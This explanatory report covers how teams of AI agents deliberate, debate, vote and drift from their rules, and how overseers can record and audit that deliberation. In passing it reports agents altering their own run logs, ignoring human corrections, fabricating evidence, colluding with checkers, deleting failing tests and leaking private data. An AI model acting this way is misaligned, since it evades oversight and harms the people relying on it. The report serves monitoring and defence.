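# How teams of AI agents reason and negotiate before acting, and how to monitor it

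## What happens between an instruction and an action in a team of AI agents

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text) that runs in a loop, choosing actions such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools it has, and observes the outcome, then begins again. The model only produces text. Software around it turns that text into a real command or purchase and adds the result to the model's input. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense, because it has no such loop.

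Agents form a team when what one writes or does can change what another does. Even if they are copies of the same model, each works from its own context, which is the text available to it at that moment. Information moves from one context to another only through a message or a shared file. The team's mandate is what the people it works for have asked and permitted it to do, including the limits they have set.

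Between receiving a task and acting on it, the agents write a good deal to themselves and to one another. All of this writing is called deliberation. In practice, deliberation and action alternate, because even opening a file or running a test is a small action. The actions that matter most for safety are those that change something outside the team and are hard to reverse, such as making a payment, deleting a database or restarting a server.

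### Where the deliberation happens

Before a model answers or acts, it writes text to itself, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, which other agents normally cannot read. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a product that searches the web. Its lead agent uses the trace to choose tools and decide how many helpers the question needs. The helpers use theirs after each search to judge the results and look for gaps. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental teams whose agents shared neither reasoning nor chat history and communicated only through messages or a common folder. An agent can therefore write down a doubt in its trace but leave it out of its message, and the rest of the team will carry on unaware of it.

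Messages are the most obvious channel, and they can be free text or forms with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues illustrate why the choice matters with an invented case in which a contractor asks an office chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that is accurate but omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had been a form, the empty airport field would have stopped the purchase and prompted a question back.

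Agents also affect one another through shared memory and files, often without sending a message. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to memory at the start, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the plan might otherwise be lost. The message board that OpenAI agents used in July 2026, discussed in a later section, is another example. Messages can also be stored as files. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's manual for an experimental feature of its coding agent, describes each agent's mailbox as a file on the user's computer. This helps an overseer, who can copy the file and keep it.

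The last step before an action is approval. The software holds a command until a person or a program allows it. Claude Code originally asked its user before running any command or changing any file. People who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In August 2026 the company changed the default for most of its subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) now checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person. When a member of a Claude Code team works in planning mode and sends its finished plan to the lead agent, the software approves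 the plan automatically, without the lead reviewing it. The member's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. Anyone reading such a team's record has to find out whether each "approved" means that a person read the request or only that a program allowed it.

### Common arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a vote, in which each agent answers alone and a program counts the answers. Because the agents don't discuss their answers, they can't lead each other into mistakes or correct them. A vote helps to the extent that the agents make different errors, but copies of one model often make the same ones.

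In a debate, agents state their answers, read one another's arguments and revise their answers over several rounds. The survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists debate as a way to make reasoning more accurate. Debate can also lead to conformity, in which an agent changes its answer because others disagree, not because of the reasons they give.

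A coordinator gives each subagent a different part of the work, rather than collecting their opinions on the same question. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, assigns each a part of the question, and combines their results. The results depend heavily on how the assignments are worded. When early versions of the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Claude Code teams follow this pattern more loosely, with members taking tasks from a shared list and messaging each other directly.

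Finally, agents may negotiate for different people. Negotiation is an exchange of offers, claims and promises between agents whose goals or instructions differ. Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of the retailer Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets. An agent in this position may have to withhold information, because if it reveals the highest price it is allowed to pay, it will probably end up paying that price.

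Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were connecting agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents. Elsewhere, agents came into contact mostly by accident, in shared documents, calendars and codebases.

### An example: four agents and a software update

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an online appointment service for medical clinics. One afternoon a supplier releases an update to the software on the company's server, and the company asks four agents to decide whether to install it at 11 that night. Their mandate is to keep the service secure and available, with one firm rule that a person must approve any downtime, meaning any period when the clinics cannot use the service. Only the server agent can run the installation command.

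Each agent begins with two facts that the others do not have.

| Agent | What it knows at the start |
|---|---|
| Security agent | 1. The update repairs a flaw that attackers are already exploiting at other companies. 2. A filter that went live this morning blocks the known form of the attack. |
| Server agent | 3. Installation stops the server for about twenty minutes. 4. The spare server, which would normally take over, is away for repair. |
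| Database agent | 5. The update converts the appointment records to a format that the old software cannot read. 6. Last night's backup failed, and the newest usable copy is three days old. |
| Customer agent | 7. A large group of clinics opens bookings for a vaccination campaign at 11 p.m. tonight. 8. The only manager who may approve downtime leaves at 9 p.m. and cannot be reached afterwards. |

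All eight facts are critical, meaning that leaving one out could change the decision. Several of them mean little alone. A twenty-minute stop is harmless if the spare server takes over, but only fact 4 shows that it will not, so the rule about downtime applies. A change of format is routine when there is a fresh backup, but facts 5 and 6 together mean that if the update goes wrong, the clinics would lose three days of appointments by returning to the old software. Fact 1 without fact 2 is a strong reason to install the update at once. An agent that knew everything in the table would leave the server alone that night, have a new backup made, and ask the manager before 9 p.m. when to install the update.

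### Wrong answers, unsupported conclusions and drift

Suppose the database agent misreads a date and reports that the backup is from last night. This is an ordinary mistake that appears in one line of the record, and anyone who looks at the backup can correct it.

An unsupported conclusion is a claim the agents act on that cannot be traced to adequate evidence available to them. For example, the server agent suggests that hardly any clinic will be online at 11 p.m., the security agent repeats this, and the final summary lists it as agreed, although no agent looked at the bookings. The claim would still be unsupported on a night when it happened to be true. A team can also reach a false conclusion on reasonable evidence, such as when it relies on a supplier's notes that give the wrong installation time. Truth and support therefore need separate checks. Checking support means finding where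 a claim entered the conversation and what evidence there was for it at that point.

Drift is a gradual move of the agents' goals, limits or shared beliefs away from the mandate or the evidence. In the example, a summary might turn the rule "a person must approve any downtime" into "get approval for long outages", and two messages later an agent might remark that twenty minutes is not long. None of these messages has to be false, and a reader can see the change only by comparing the last version of the rule with the first. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint drift. In its account, a rule has force when it is available at the moment of action, attached to the authority under which the agent acts, checkable against the action's real effect, and possible to reconstruct afterwards. Drift begins when one of these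 conditions weakens. The paper's coding example is an instruction not to delete anything outside one folder, which turns into "clean up irrelevant files". Each agent may appear to obey, and the original rule may still be in the prompt, but it no longer controls what the agents do.

Agents' beliefs can also drift. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and from then on every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The search lasted four days and took more than eight hours of each agent's time, while people repeatedly told the agents that there was no list. The episode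 shows how a file can make an unsupported claim look like evidence, but we can't infer much from a single case with models that are now old about how often this happens.

### Three ways in which a group fails

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts group failures into three types, based on whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives.

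Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The four agents in the update example share an employer and a goal, so they are most likely to fail in this way. For example, the database agent might not mention the backup because it assumes the server agent has checked.

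Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Examples include lawsuits, wars and overfishing. In a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues cite, fifteen language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. If the customer agent worked for the clinics instead of the company, it might exaggerate the vaccination campaign to push the outage to another week, and the security agent might respond by exaggerating the attack.

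Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group don't want. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, their margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were far simpler than today's agents, and the collusion is inferred from prices rather than from a record of any agreement. In a team of AI agents, the most important relationship to monitor is between an agent that acts and the agent that is supposed to check it. If both score well when tasks close quickly, a reviewer may stop checking the server agent's proposals and approve them all.

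Hammond and colleagues treat plain incompetence and vulnerability to attack as risk factors, separate from the three types. They also expect miscoordination to fade as models become better at communicating, whereas conflict and collusion could get worse. The prediction about miscoordination now looks doubtful.

### Why the stage before the action matters

An experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues gives reason for doubt. They asked Claude models to build a program that identifies hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tried, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. On a second task, building a news recommender that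 was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower on safety. No program could meet both the safety and cost targets the researchers had set, so part of the gap reflects a different trade-off rather than a mistake, and "miscoordination" describes it only loosely. Still, the team's operator could not have predicted either gap by testing the model alone, or the large gap on one task from the small gap on the other.

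Testing the agents individually therefore leaves a gap, which the record of what the team wrote before it acted can partly fill. A monitor (a person, program or model that reads the record and can raise an alarm) may notice at 8 p.m. that "any downtime" has turned into "long outages". The agents have not yet acted on the error, and the remedy is escalation, which means stopping them and passing the decision to a person, here a manager who is still at work. By 11.05 p.m. the new software has begun converting the appointment records, which can be restored only from a three-day-old copy. Waiting to check the finished product is even riskier when the damage happens along the way. Li and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose final patch works and whose final message reads well, although it has already leaked an access key in an internal message or deleted a failing test.

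Seeing an error doesn't guarantee that anyone stops it. People watching the AI Village noticed the mistake and said so, but the agents went on searching. Agents can also act faster than any reviewer can read, which is a reason to hold consequential actions until a check has finished. But if every action is held, tired reviewers may again approve them without checking properly. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice between acting and holding explicit. The operator declares beforehand how many wrong actions are tolerable, and after deliberating, the team either acts on its answer or hands the question to a person.

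## Deciding whether agents should confer, and by what rules

Debate takes more computation than a vote and makes the agents less independent, so it is worthwhile only if it corrects more mistakes than it spreads. Researchers have mostly studied this in debates over test questions with known answers, where they can tell a correction from a new mistake.

### One round of debate

The usual procedure comes from Yilun Du and four colleagues, who first posted it in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran it with groups of three agents in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, and one of their arithmetic questions can illustrate the steps. A man is choosing between two party venues. The first charges $200 plus about $5 a guest for food, and the second charges $25 a guest, food included. They cost the same for 10 guests.

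Each agent first receives the question alone and writes an answer with a short explanation. Suppose agent A answers 10, while B and C forget the food and answer 8. The software then sends each agent a new prompt containing the question, its own previous response and the other two responses. The prompt includes an instruction to use "the reasoning from other agents as additional advice" and give an updated answer. If the responses are too long to fit, another call to a model summarises them. The round ends when all three agents have written their new answers. Wynn and colleagues ran two such rounds and took the majority answer as final.

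A vote on the first answers would have given 8. Debate can correct that answer if B and C check A's line about the food and see what they left out. It can also leave the team unanimous on 8 if A gives in because it is outnumbered. If two agents had started with 10 and one with 8, the first vote would have been right, and debate could only have made the result worse.

Early studies by Du's group and others found that debate, usually among copies of a single model, raised accuracy on arithmetic and strategic reasoning. However, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) point out in *The Cost of Consensus* that single models already scored high on many of those tests, which left little room to see how discussion affected the answers.

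### What a vote gains, and why copies gain less

If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent (one agent's error doesn't change the chance that another errs), the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, which adds 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, or 94.2% with five such agents.

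If all three agents fail on the same questions, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. If they share one answer on half the questions and answer independently on the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, explains the gain from independent answers. It also shows that voting lowers accuracy when independent agents are wrong more often than right. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

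Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because, when given the same question, they draw their answers at random from the same probabilities. The model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its input determine those probabilities. If a wrong answer has a 90% chance, about nine in ten copies will give it, and it will win the vote.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of agents making the same choices even when they had many options. Thirty agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program.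 The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. The company expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on its models.

How often copies of a model get the same questions wrong differs between models, and results from Wynn and colleagues allow a rough check. On grade-school arithmetic, a single GPT-4o-mini agent was right 93.2% of the time, and a vote of three copies before any debate was right 94.0% of the time. If the copies' errors were independent, the vote would have been right 98.7% of the time. A single Llama-3.1-8B agent, a weaker model, scored 76.4%, and a vote of three copies scored 87.6%, close to the 85.9% expected from independent errors. An operator can run the same comparison on past questions before paying for extra copies.

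### How agents lose right answers

Even if agents' first answers are independent, their later answers are not once they have read each other's. Wynn and colleagues tested how debate affects accuracy, using three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) in ten groups of three. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic, and repeated this five times. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, including all ten on common sense, although many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The largest drop was in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, whose accuracy on general knowledge fell from 40% to 28%.

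Agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to give up a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Conformity may explain this, but an agent is also more likely to be alone on a hard question, where it may be unsure of its own answer. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't help, and in many cases they abandoned more right answers.

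Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, call the problem sycophancy between agents. They define it as excessive agreement with another agent, which puts harmony ahead of the agent's job in the debate. A sycophantic debater drops an accurate position to match a wrong one, and a sycophantic judge echoes a confident answer without assessing it. They use three measures:

- The disagreement collapse rate starts from debates in which the agents disagree at first and at least one is right. It is the share of these that fail to end with everyone on the right answer.
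- The negative agreement rate is how often an individual agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement.
- The sycophancy score is a rating from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo), which another model, GPT-5-mini, gives after reading the exchange.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated common-sense questions for five rounds. When only one of them began with the right answer, they failed to agree on that answer 86% of the time. But their overall accuracy was only about a point below a single agent's (83.7% against 85.0%), because most questions caused no disagreement. Across the common-sense debates, agents with high sycophancy scores abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model that scored sycophancy was shown the same changes of answer that the other measure counts.

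Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether peers' arguments were useful by comparing debate with private revision. Ten copies of a small model answered a question, then revised their answers twice before a final vote. In debate, each copy read the other nine copies' responses. In private revision, which the paper calls isolated self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two difficult tests.

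| Test and model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Private revision | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Science and logic, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Science and logic, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
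| Science and logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Private revision did at least as well as debate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be chance. Anyone who compared only the first two columns would miss this and often credit debate with a large gain. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

Bertalanič and Fortuna trace the losses to three failure paths. One is conformity. On science and logic, the Qwen agents adopted the most common answer among their peers 85.5% of the time, and 77.2% of the time when each saw only two peers. These figures include agents persuaded by a good argument, so they overstate blind copying. Another is fragility, in which the added text disrupts an agent's correct reasoning. Ministral agents with a right answer in arithmetic lost it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. Agreement within the team also fell,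 so they were not simply joining a majority.

On the third path, the final vote discards a right answer that some agent still holds. In Ministral's arithmetic debates, at least one agent had the right answer at the end in 53.0% of cases, but the team gave it in only 20.7%. Votes after private revision also lose right answers. For Qwen on science and logic, the gap between these two rates was 13.7 points after debate and 21.0 points after private revision, so it can't explain why debate did worse there. It is more worrying that at least one agent still had the right answer in only 74.3% of cases after debate, compared with 87.7% after private revision, because no voting rule can recover an answer that every agent has dropped.

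Replies cut off by a token limit are a simpler fault that can look like any of these in the record. With a limit of 350 tokens per reply, 82% of Ministral's answers in the last round of the science debates stopped before the final line, and debate scored 26 points below private revision. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, no replies were cut off and the gap shrank to 3 points. Before blaming peer pressure, an overseer should check that the token limit let the agents finish their replies.

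### Counting corrections as well as losses

A list of abandoned right answers is only half of the account. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, compare the majority before and after each debate. They call a change from right to wrong a collapse and a change from wrong to right a correction. In their experiments three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions alone and then discuss them for three rounds. One group, running on the model GLM-4.6, produced these results on 200 questions:

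| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before debate** | 146 | 6 (collapses) |
| **Wrong before debate** | 5 (corrections) | 43 |

Debate changed the result on eleven questions, correcting five wrong answers and spoiling six right ones, so accuracy only moved from 76.0% to 75.5%. If a wrong action does much more harm than a missed opportunity, those six new errors may matter more than the average.

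Over 6,925 debates the researchers recorded 253 collapses, 59% of which began in the first round of discussion. In the 6,525 debates among models they ran locally, always keeping the team's first majority would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points, so debate clearly improved on a first vote of three. A narrower rule, which restored the first majority only if it changed in the first round, did slightly better than letting the debates run, preventing 74 collapses and losing 56 corrections. However, the researchers tested this rule on a set of debates with unusually many collapses.

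Li, Liu and Yuen also tried private revision, and their result contradicts *The Cost of Consensus*. In eleven tests with models that reason at length before answering, private revision always produced fewer right answers than debate, although in four of the tests the difference could be chance. Differences in design may explain the contradiction. Bertalanič and Fortuna used ten agents on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, which may have removed the useful part of an argument. Li, Liu and Yuen used three agents, which often end in a tie without discussion. Across a wider set of multiple-choice tests, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points worse than debate when ties counted as wrong. When the researchers instead scored each tie as a random choice would score on average, the difference ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. Much of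 debate's benefit in a small team may therefore come from breaking ties.

### Debate against a vote at the same cost

Three agents that answer once and then debate for three rounds write twelve answers in total and also read one another's. A fair comparison gives the same computing budget to agents that never talk.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports such a test with small models. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests of mathematical word problems, general knowledge and common sense. It made no difference on a separate test of plain arithmetic, where single agents already scored near the maximum. The advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a vote over nine separate answers from the same model, which used the same budget, and the vote won by 2.3 points on common sense. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980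 comparisons at equal token budgets, and debate was clearly ahead in only 0.5%. Voting's lead was largest when tokens were scarce, because reading what peers wrote takes tokens that an agent could use for its own reasoning, and it nearly vanished when tokens were plentiful. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

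When a question has a definite answer and every agent has the same information, the sensible default is therefore for agents to answer separately and then vote. The case for conferring is stronger under other conditions.

One is that somebody regulates who influences whom. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained two small control programs to steer a debate. After each round, software measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One program then decides which peers each agent will read next, and the other adjusts how random each agent's writing is. With the model Qwen3-8B, they compared nine methods on four mathematics tests and four question-answering tests. The table gives the average results of four of these methods:

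| Method | Mathematics: right answers | Mathematics: tokens per task | Questions: right answers | Questions: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of the agents' first answers | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Vote over 16 separate answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| Regulated debate | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

Regulated debate beat the 16-answer vote with fewer tokens, so extra tokens don't explain the gain here. But the control programs, unlike the voting methods, had learned from practice questions with known answers. A team whose work doesn't produce known answers would struggle to build such programs.

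Conferring is also necessary when the agents have different information. In the software-update example, a vote can't combine the server agent's information about downtime with the customer agent's information about the manager's hours. The debates above don't test this, because every agent sees the same question. Discussion often fails to bring out such information, as a later section explains.

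Finally, agents can confer to divide up work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. However, the separate agents were confined to the core code, and about half of the group's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. They found only 12 flaws in common, so running both methods found more flaws than running either one alone.

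### Setting the rules

**First answers.** In the debates described here, agents write their first answers before seeing one another's. An operator should keep that step and save the answers, because they provide an uninfluenced vote to fall back on and make it possible to count collapses and corrections later. None of these experiments tested the effect of removing the step, so the argument for it rests on the statistical advantage of independent votes and on how readily agents conform after reading even two peers' answers.

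**Agents and rounds.** Two agents are a poor choice for a debate that ends in a vote, because they can't form a majority when they disagree. Yao and colleagues tested copies of Qwen3-32B on general knowledge and measured accuracy of 66.5% for one agent, 66.6% for two and 72.1% for three. More rounds help little. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, accuracy rose from 84.6% on the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, and further rounds added nothing. Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy grew in later rounds, and they recommend stopping after two or three. However, stopping early won't prevent most collapses, because so many begin in the first round.

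Letting every agent read every other agent's answer uses many tokens. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had each Qwen agent read two peers instead of nine, accuracy on science and logic stayed at 60.7% and token use fell by more than half. Having each agent revise its answer privately, without reading any peers, was still more accurate and used fewer tokens. The choice of peers may matter more than their number, since removing the peer-selection program hurt the performance of Wu and colleagues' system more than removing any other component.

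**Same or different models.** Different models make different mistakes, so they can catch more of each other's errors in a debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of initial majorities that were wrong, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. But the models need to be similarly strong. When Wynn and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral, debate raised the group's score on general knowledge from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini on its own scored 82.6%.

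Giving copies of a model different personalities is an easier way to create variety. Yao and colleagues wrote eight instructions, ranging from one for a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first to one for a "peacemaker" that tries to please. Teams of peacemakers usually did worst, and the best teams often mixed peacemakers with troublemakers. When one Llama agent worked with one Qwen agent, the best and worst combinations of instructions were 5.9 points apart on general knowledge. The instructions made little difference when two copies of the same model answered common sense questions.

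An operator can also test how easily a model yields to counterarguments before putting it in a team. Li, Liu and Yuen ask a model a question again with counterarguments of four strengths, each presented either alone or with the news that two other agents agree. Across seven model families, those that changed their answers more often in this test also lost more correct majorities in debate (a rank correlation of 0.89). However, seven families is a small sample, and the model's ordinary accuracy predicts these losses almost as well. How often a model changes its answer during debate predicts them less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.2%.

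**Limits on revision.** When a team has to agree on a quantity rather than pick an option, the loss of independence does harm in a different way. Suppose an installation takes 20 minutes, and two agents estimate 16 and 28. Their average, 22, is closer than either estimate because the errors partly cancel. If the agents talk first and both settle on 28, the errors no longer cancel, and the average is off by 8 minutes.

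In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), agents with different specialities used historical market data to propose share portfolios, criticise one another's and revise their own. Their portfolios converged, mostly at the first revision. In one debate format with four agents and five rounds, the agents' proposed cash holdings ranged from 10% to 50% of the portfolio at the start and from 55% to 61% at the end. Telling the agents to resist agreement had no measurable effect. When the portfolios had become too similar, a hard rule stopped each agent from changing its portfolio by more than 10% in a revision. This rule raised the Sharpe ratio, which is return relative to risk, by 0.14 over 35 market scenarios.

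The evidence for the rule is weak. The improvement disappeared when the researchers added a third agent to the team of two, and the rule was one of several remedies they tried, so chance could have produced the result. In a larger set of runs, the debating teams beat a portfolio with equal amounts of every share only a third of the time. The convergence is better documented, and an overseer can look for it by comparing each agent's first proposal with its first revision.

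**Voting or consensus.** A vote lets agents keep disagreeing, whereas requiring consensus gives an outnumbered agent another reason to give in. An operator who wants unanimity before a risky action can check whether the agents agree in their first answers, given privately before any discussion, and send the case to a person if they don't.

A judge, meaning another agent that reads the debate and picks an answer, helps most with only two debaters. On common-sense questions, Yao and colleagues found that a judge raised the accuracy of a Qwen and Llama pair from 81.0% to 86.5%, partly because it could settle disagreements that the pair left open. With three debaters, the gain was usually one or two percentage points. Instructing the judge to be more or less agreeable made little difference. A judge can also introduce errors. When Huang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, in three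 of six runs it invested in a company that was not on the list of permitted shares. Ordinary software can catch this error by checking the judge's decision against the permitted options.

**Questions without an answer key.** In planning or policy work, nobody can count collapses and corrections. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) warns that agreement on such questions may come from imitation or from one dominant agent, and proposes measuring how the agents reached it. Its measure of domination counts how often the other agents move towards each agent's earlier position, giving more weight to moves that come with good reasons. The score runs from 0, when all agents have equal influence, to 1, when a single agent has all of it. Another measure shows whether the disagreement faded gradually or vanished in one round.

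These measures matched human judgments of debate quality better than consensus did. They are harder to interpret when one agent is better informed than the rest, because the others should then follow it. They also depend on a language model to score the reasons, and if that model scores fluent agreement as a good reason, the measures will count conformity as healthy debate.

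## Recording the deliberation, and how far the record can be trusted

An overseer needs a record of what the agents wrote to notice that "any downtime" has turned into "long outages", or to count how often a debate changed a right answer to a wrong one. A transcript of the agents' messages to each other is only part of that record, because a decision also depends on what each agent wrote to itself, which files it read and what its commands actually did.

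### What a usable record holds

The table lists the main parts of a usable record and, for each one, a failure in the software-update example that an overseer could not see without that part.

| What to record | Failure that is invisible without it |
|---|---|
| Every message, with sender, recipient and time | The customer agent warns the security agent about the vaccination campaign, but nobody tells the server agent, which runs the installation. |
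| Reasoning traces | The database agent notes that last night's backup failed, then leaves this out of its message. |
| Reads and writes of shared memory | The server agent follows an old copy of the plan, which it opened before a colleague added the rule about downtime. |
| Tool calls, with the outputs the tools returned | An agent reports that the new backup works, although the test command ended in an error. |
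| Approvals, with who or what gave them and on what information | The manager approves a two-minute restart, and the agents treat this as approval for a twenty-minute installation. |

People who log changes to shared files can easily forget to log who opened them. In the AI Village episode, a log of changes would have shown which agent created the empty contact file, but only a log of reads could have shown which agents later relied on it.

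The software that runs a command should save the output directly, because an agent's description of the output would need to be checked. Agents also shouldn't be able to edit the record. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter the logs of their own runs, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Li and colleagues propose an approval record that would reveal such changes. For each critical action, software records which agent proposed it, what permission the agent was using, what evidence it offered, which version of the rules was in force, the decision and its reason, and the time. The software then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. If *e* is the new entry, *r* is the fingerprint of the log so far and *H* is the hash function, the new fingerprint is *H*(*r*, *H*(*e*)). Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so altering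 an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can recompute the chain and compare the result with that copy. This shows whether anyone changed an entry after it was logged, but not whether the entry was true when it was written.

### What an audit of the final answer misses

Privacy tests usually check only a system's final output to the user. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures how much these tests miss when agents work together. In one medical workflow in the paper, a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending another agent the patient's complete medical record.

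Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Each scenario includes private data and a list of the items the task requires. A coordinator agent passes work to other agents, and software searches what they write for private items that are not on the list. It looks for planted marker strings and structured fields, and a language model judges the less obvious cases. The researchers analysed 4,979 runs with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

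| Where the software searched | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these | 68.9% |

When a single agent worked alone, its final answer leaked private data in 43.2% of runs. Dividing the work therefore made leaks in the final answer less common but exposed more data overall. In 41.7% of team runs, data leaked in a message or in shared memory but not in the final answer. An audit of only the final answers would have missed about three in five of the runs with a leak.

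The standard is strict, because a diagnosis that one agent sends another counts as a leak if the task doesn't require it, even when both agents belong to the same hospital and no outsider sees the message. The models are also old, so the rates may not apply to current teams. But an audit that doesn't cover the messages between agents will miss these leaks, however common they are.

### Privacy and storage costs

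A full record creates a privacy risk because it gathers in one place all the private data the agents handled. El Yagoubi and colleagues count logs among seven channels through which data can leak, and they restrict private data in logs even when an agent briefly needs that data elsewhere. They also cite Green and colleagues, who found that reasoning traces often contain sensitive data even when the final answer looks safe.

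An operator can reduce the risk by replacing names with consistent codes before saving the text, keeping the key to those codes elsewhere, limiting who can read the record and deleting it after a fixed period. Someone reviewing the clinics' update needs to know that the backup was three days old, but not whose appointments it contained. Too much masking can remove details the reviewer needs, such as the dates that show how old the backup was.

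A partial solution is to log a hash of a sensitive document and keep the document itself in a protected store. An auditor with access to the store can then use the hash to confirm that the document is the one the agents used.

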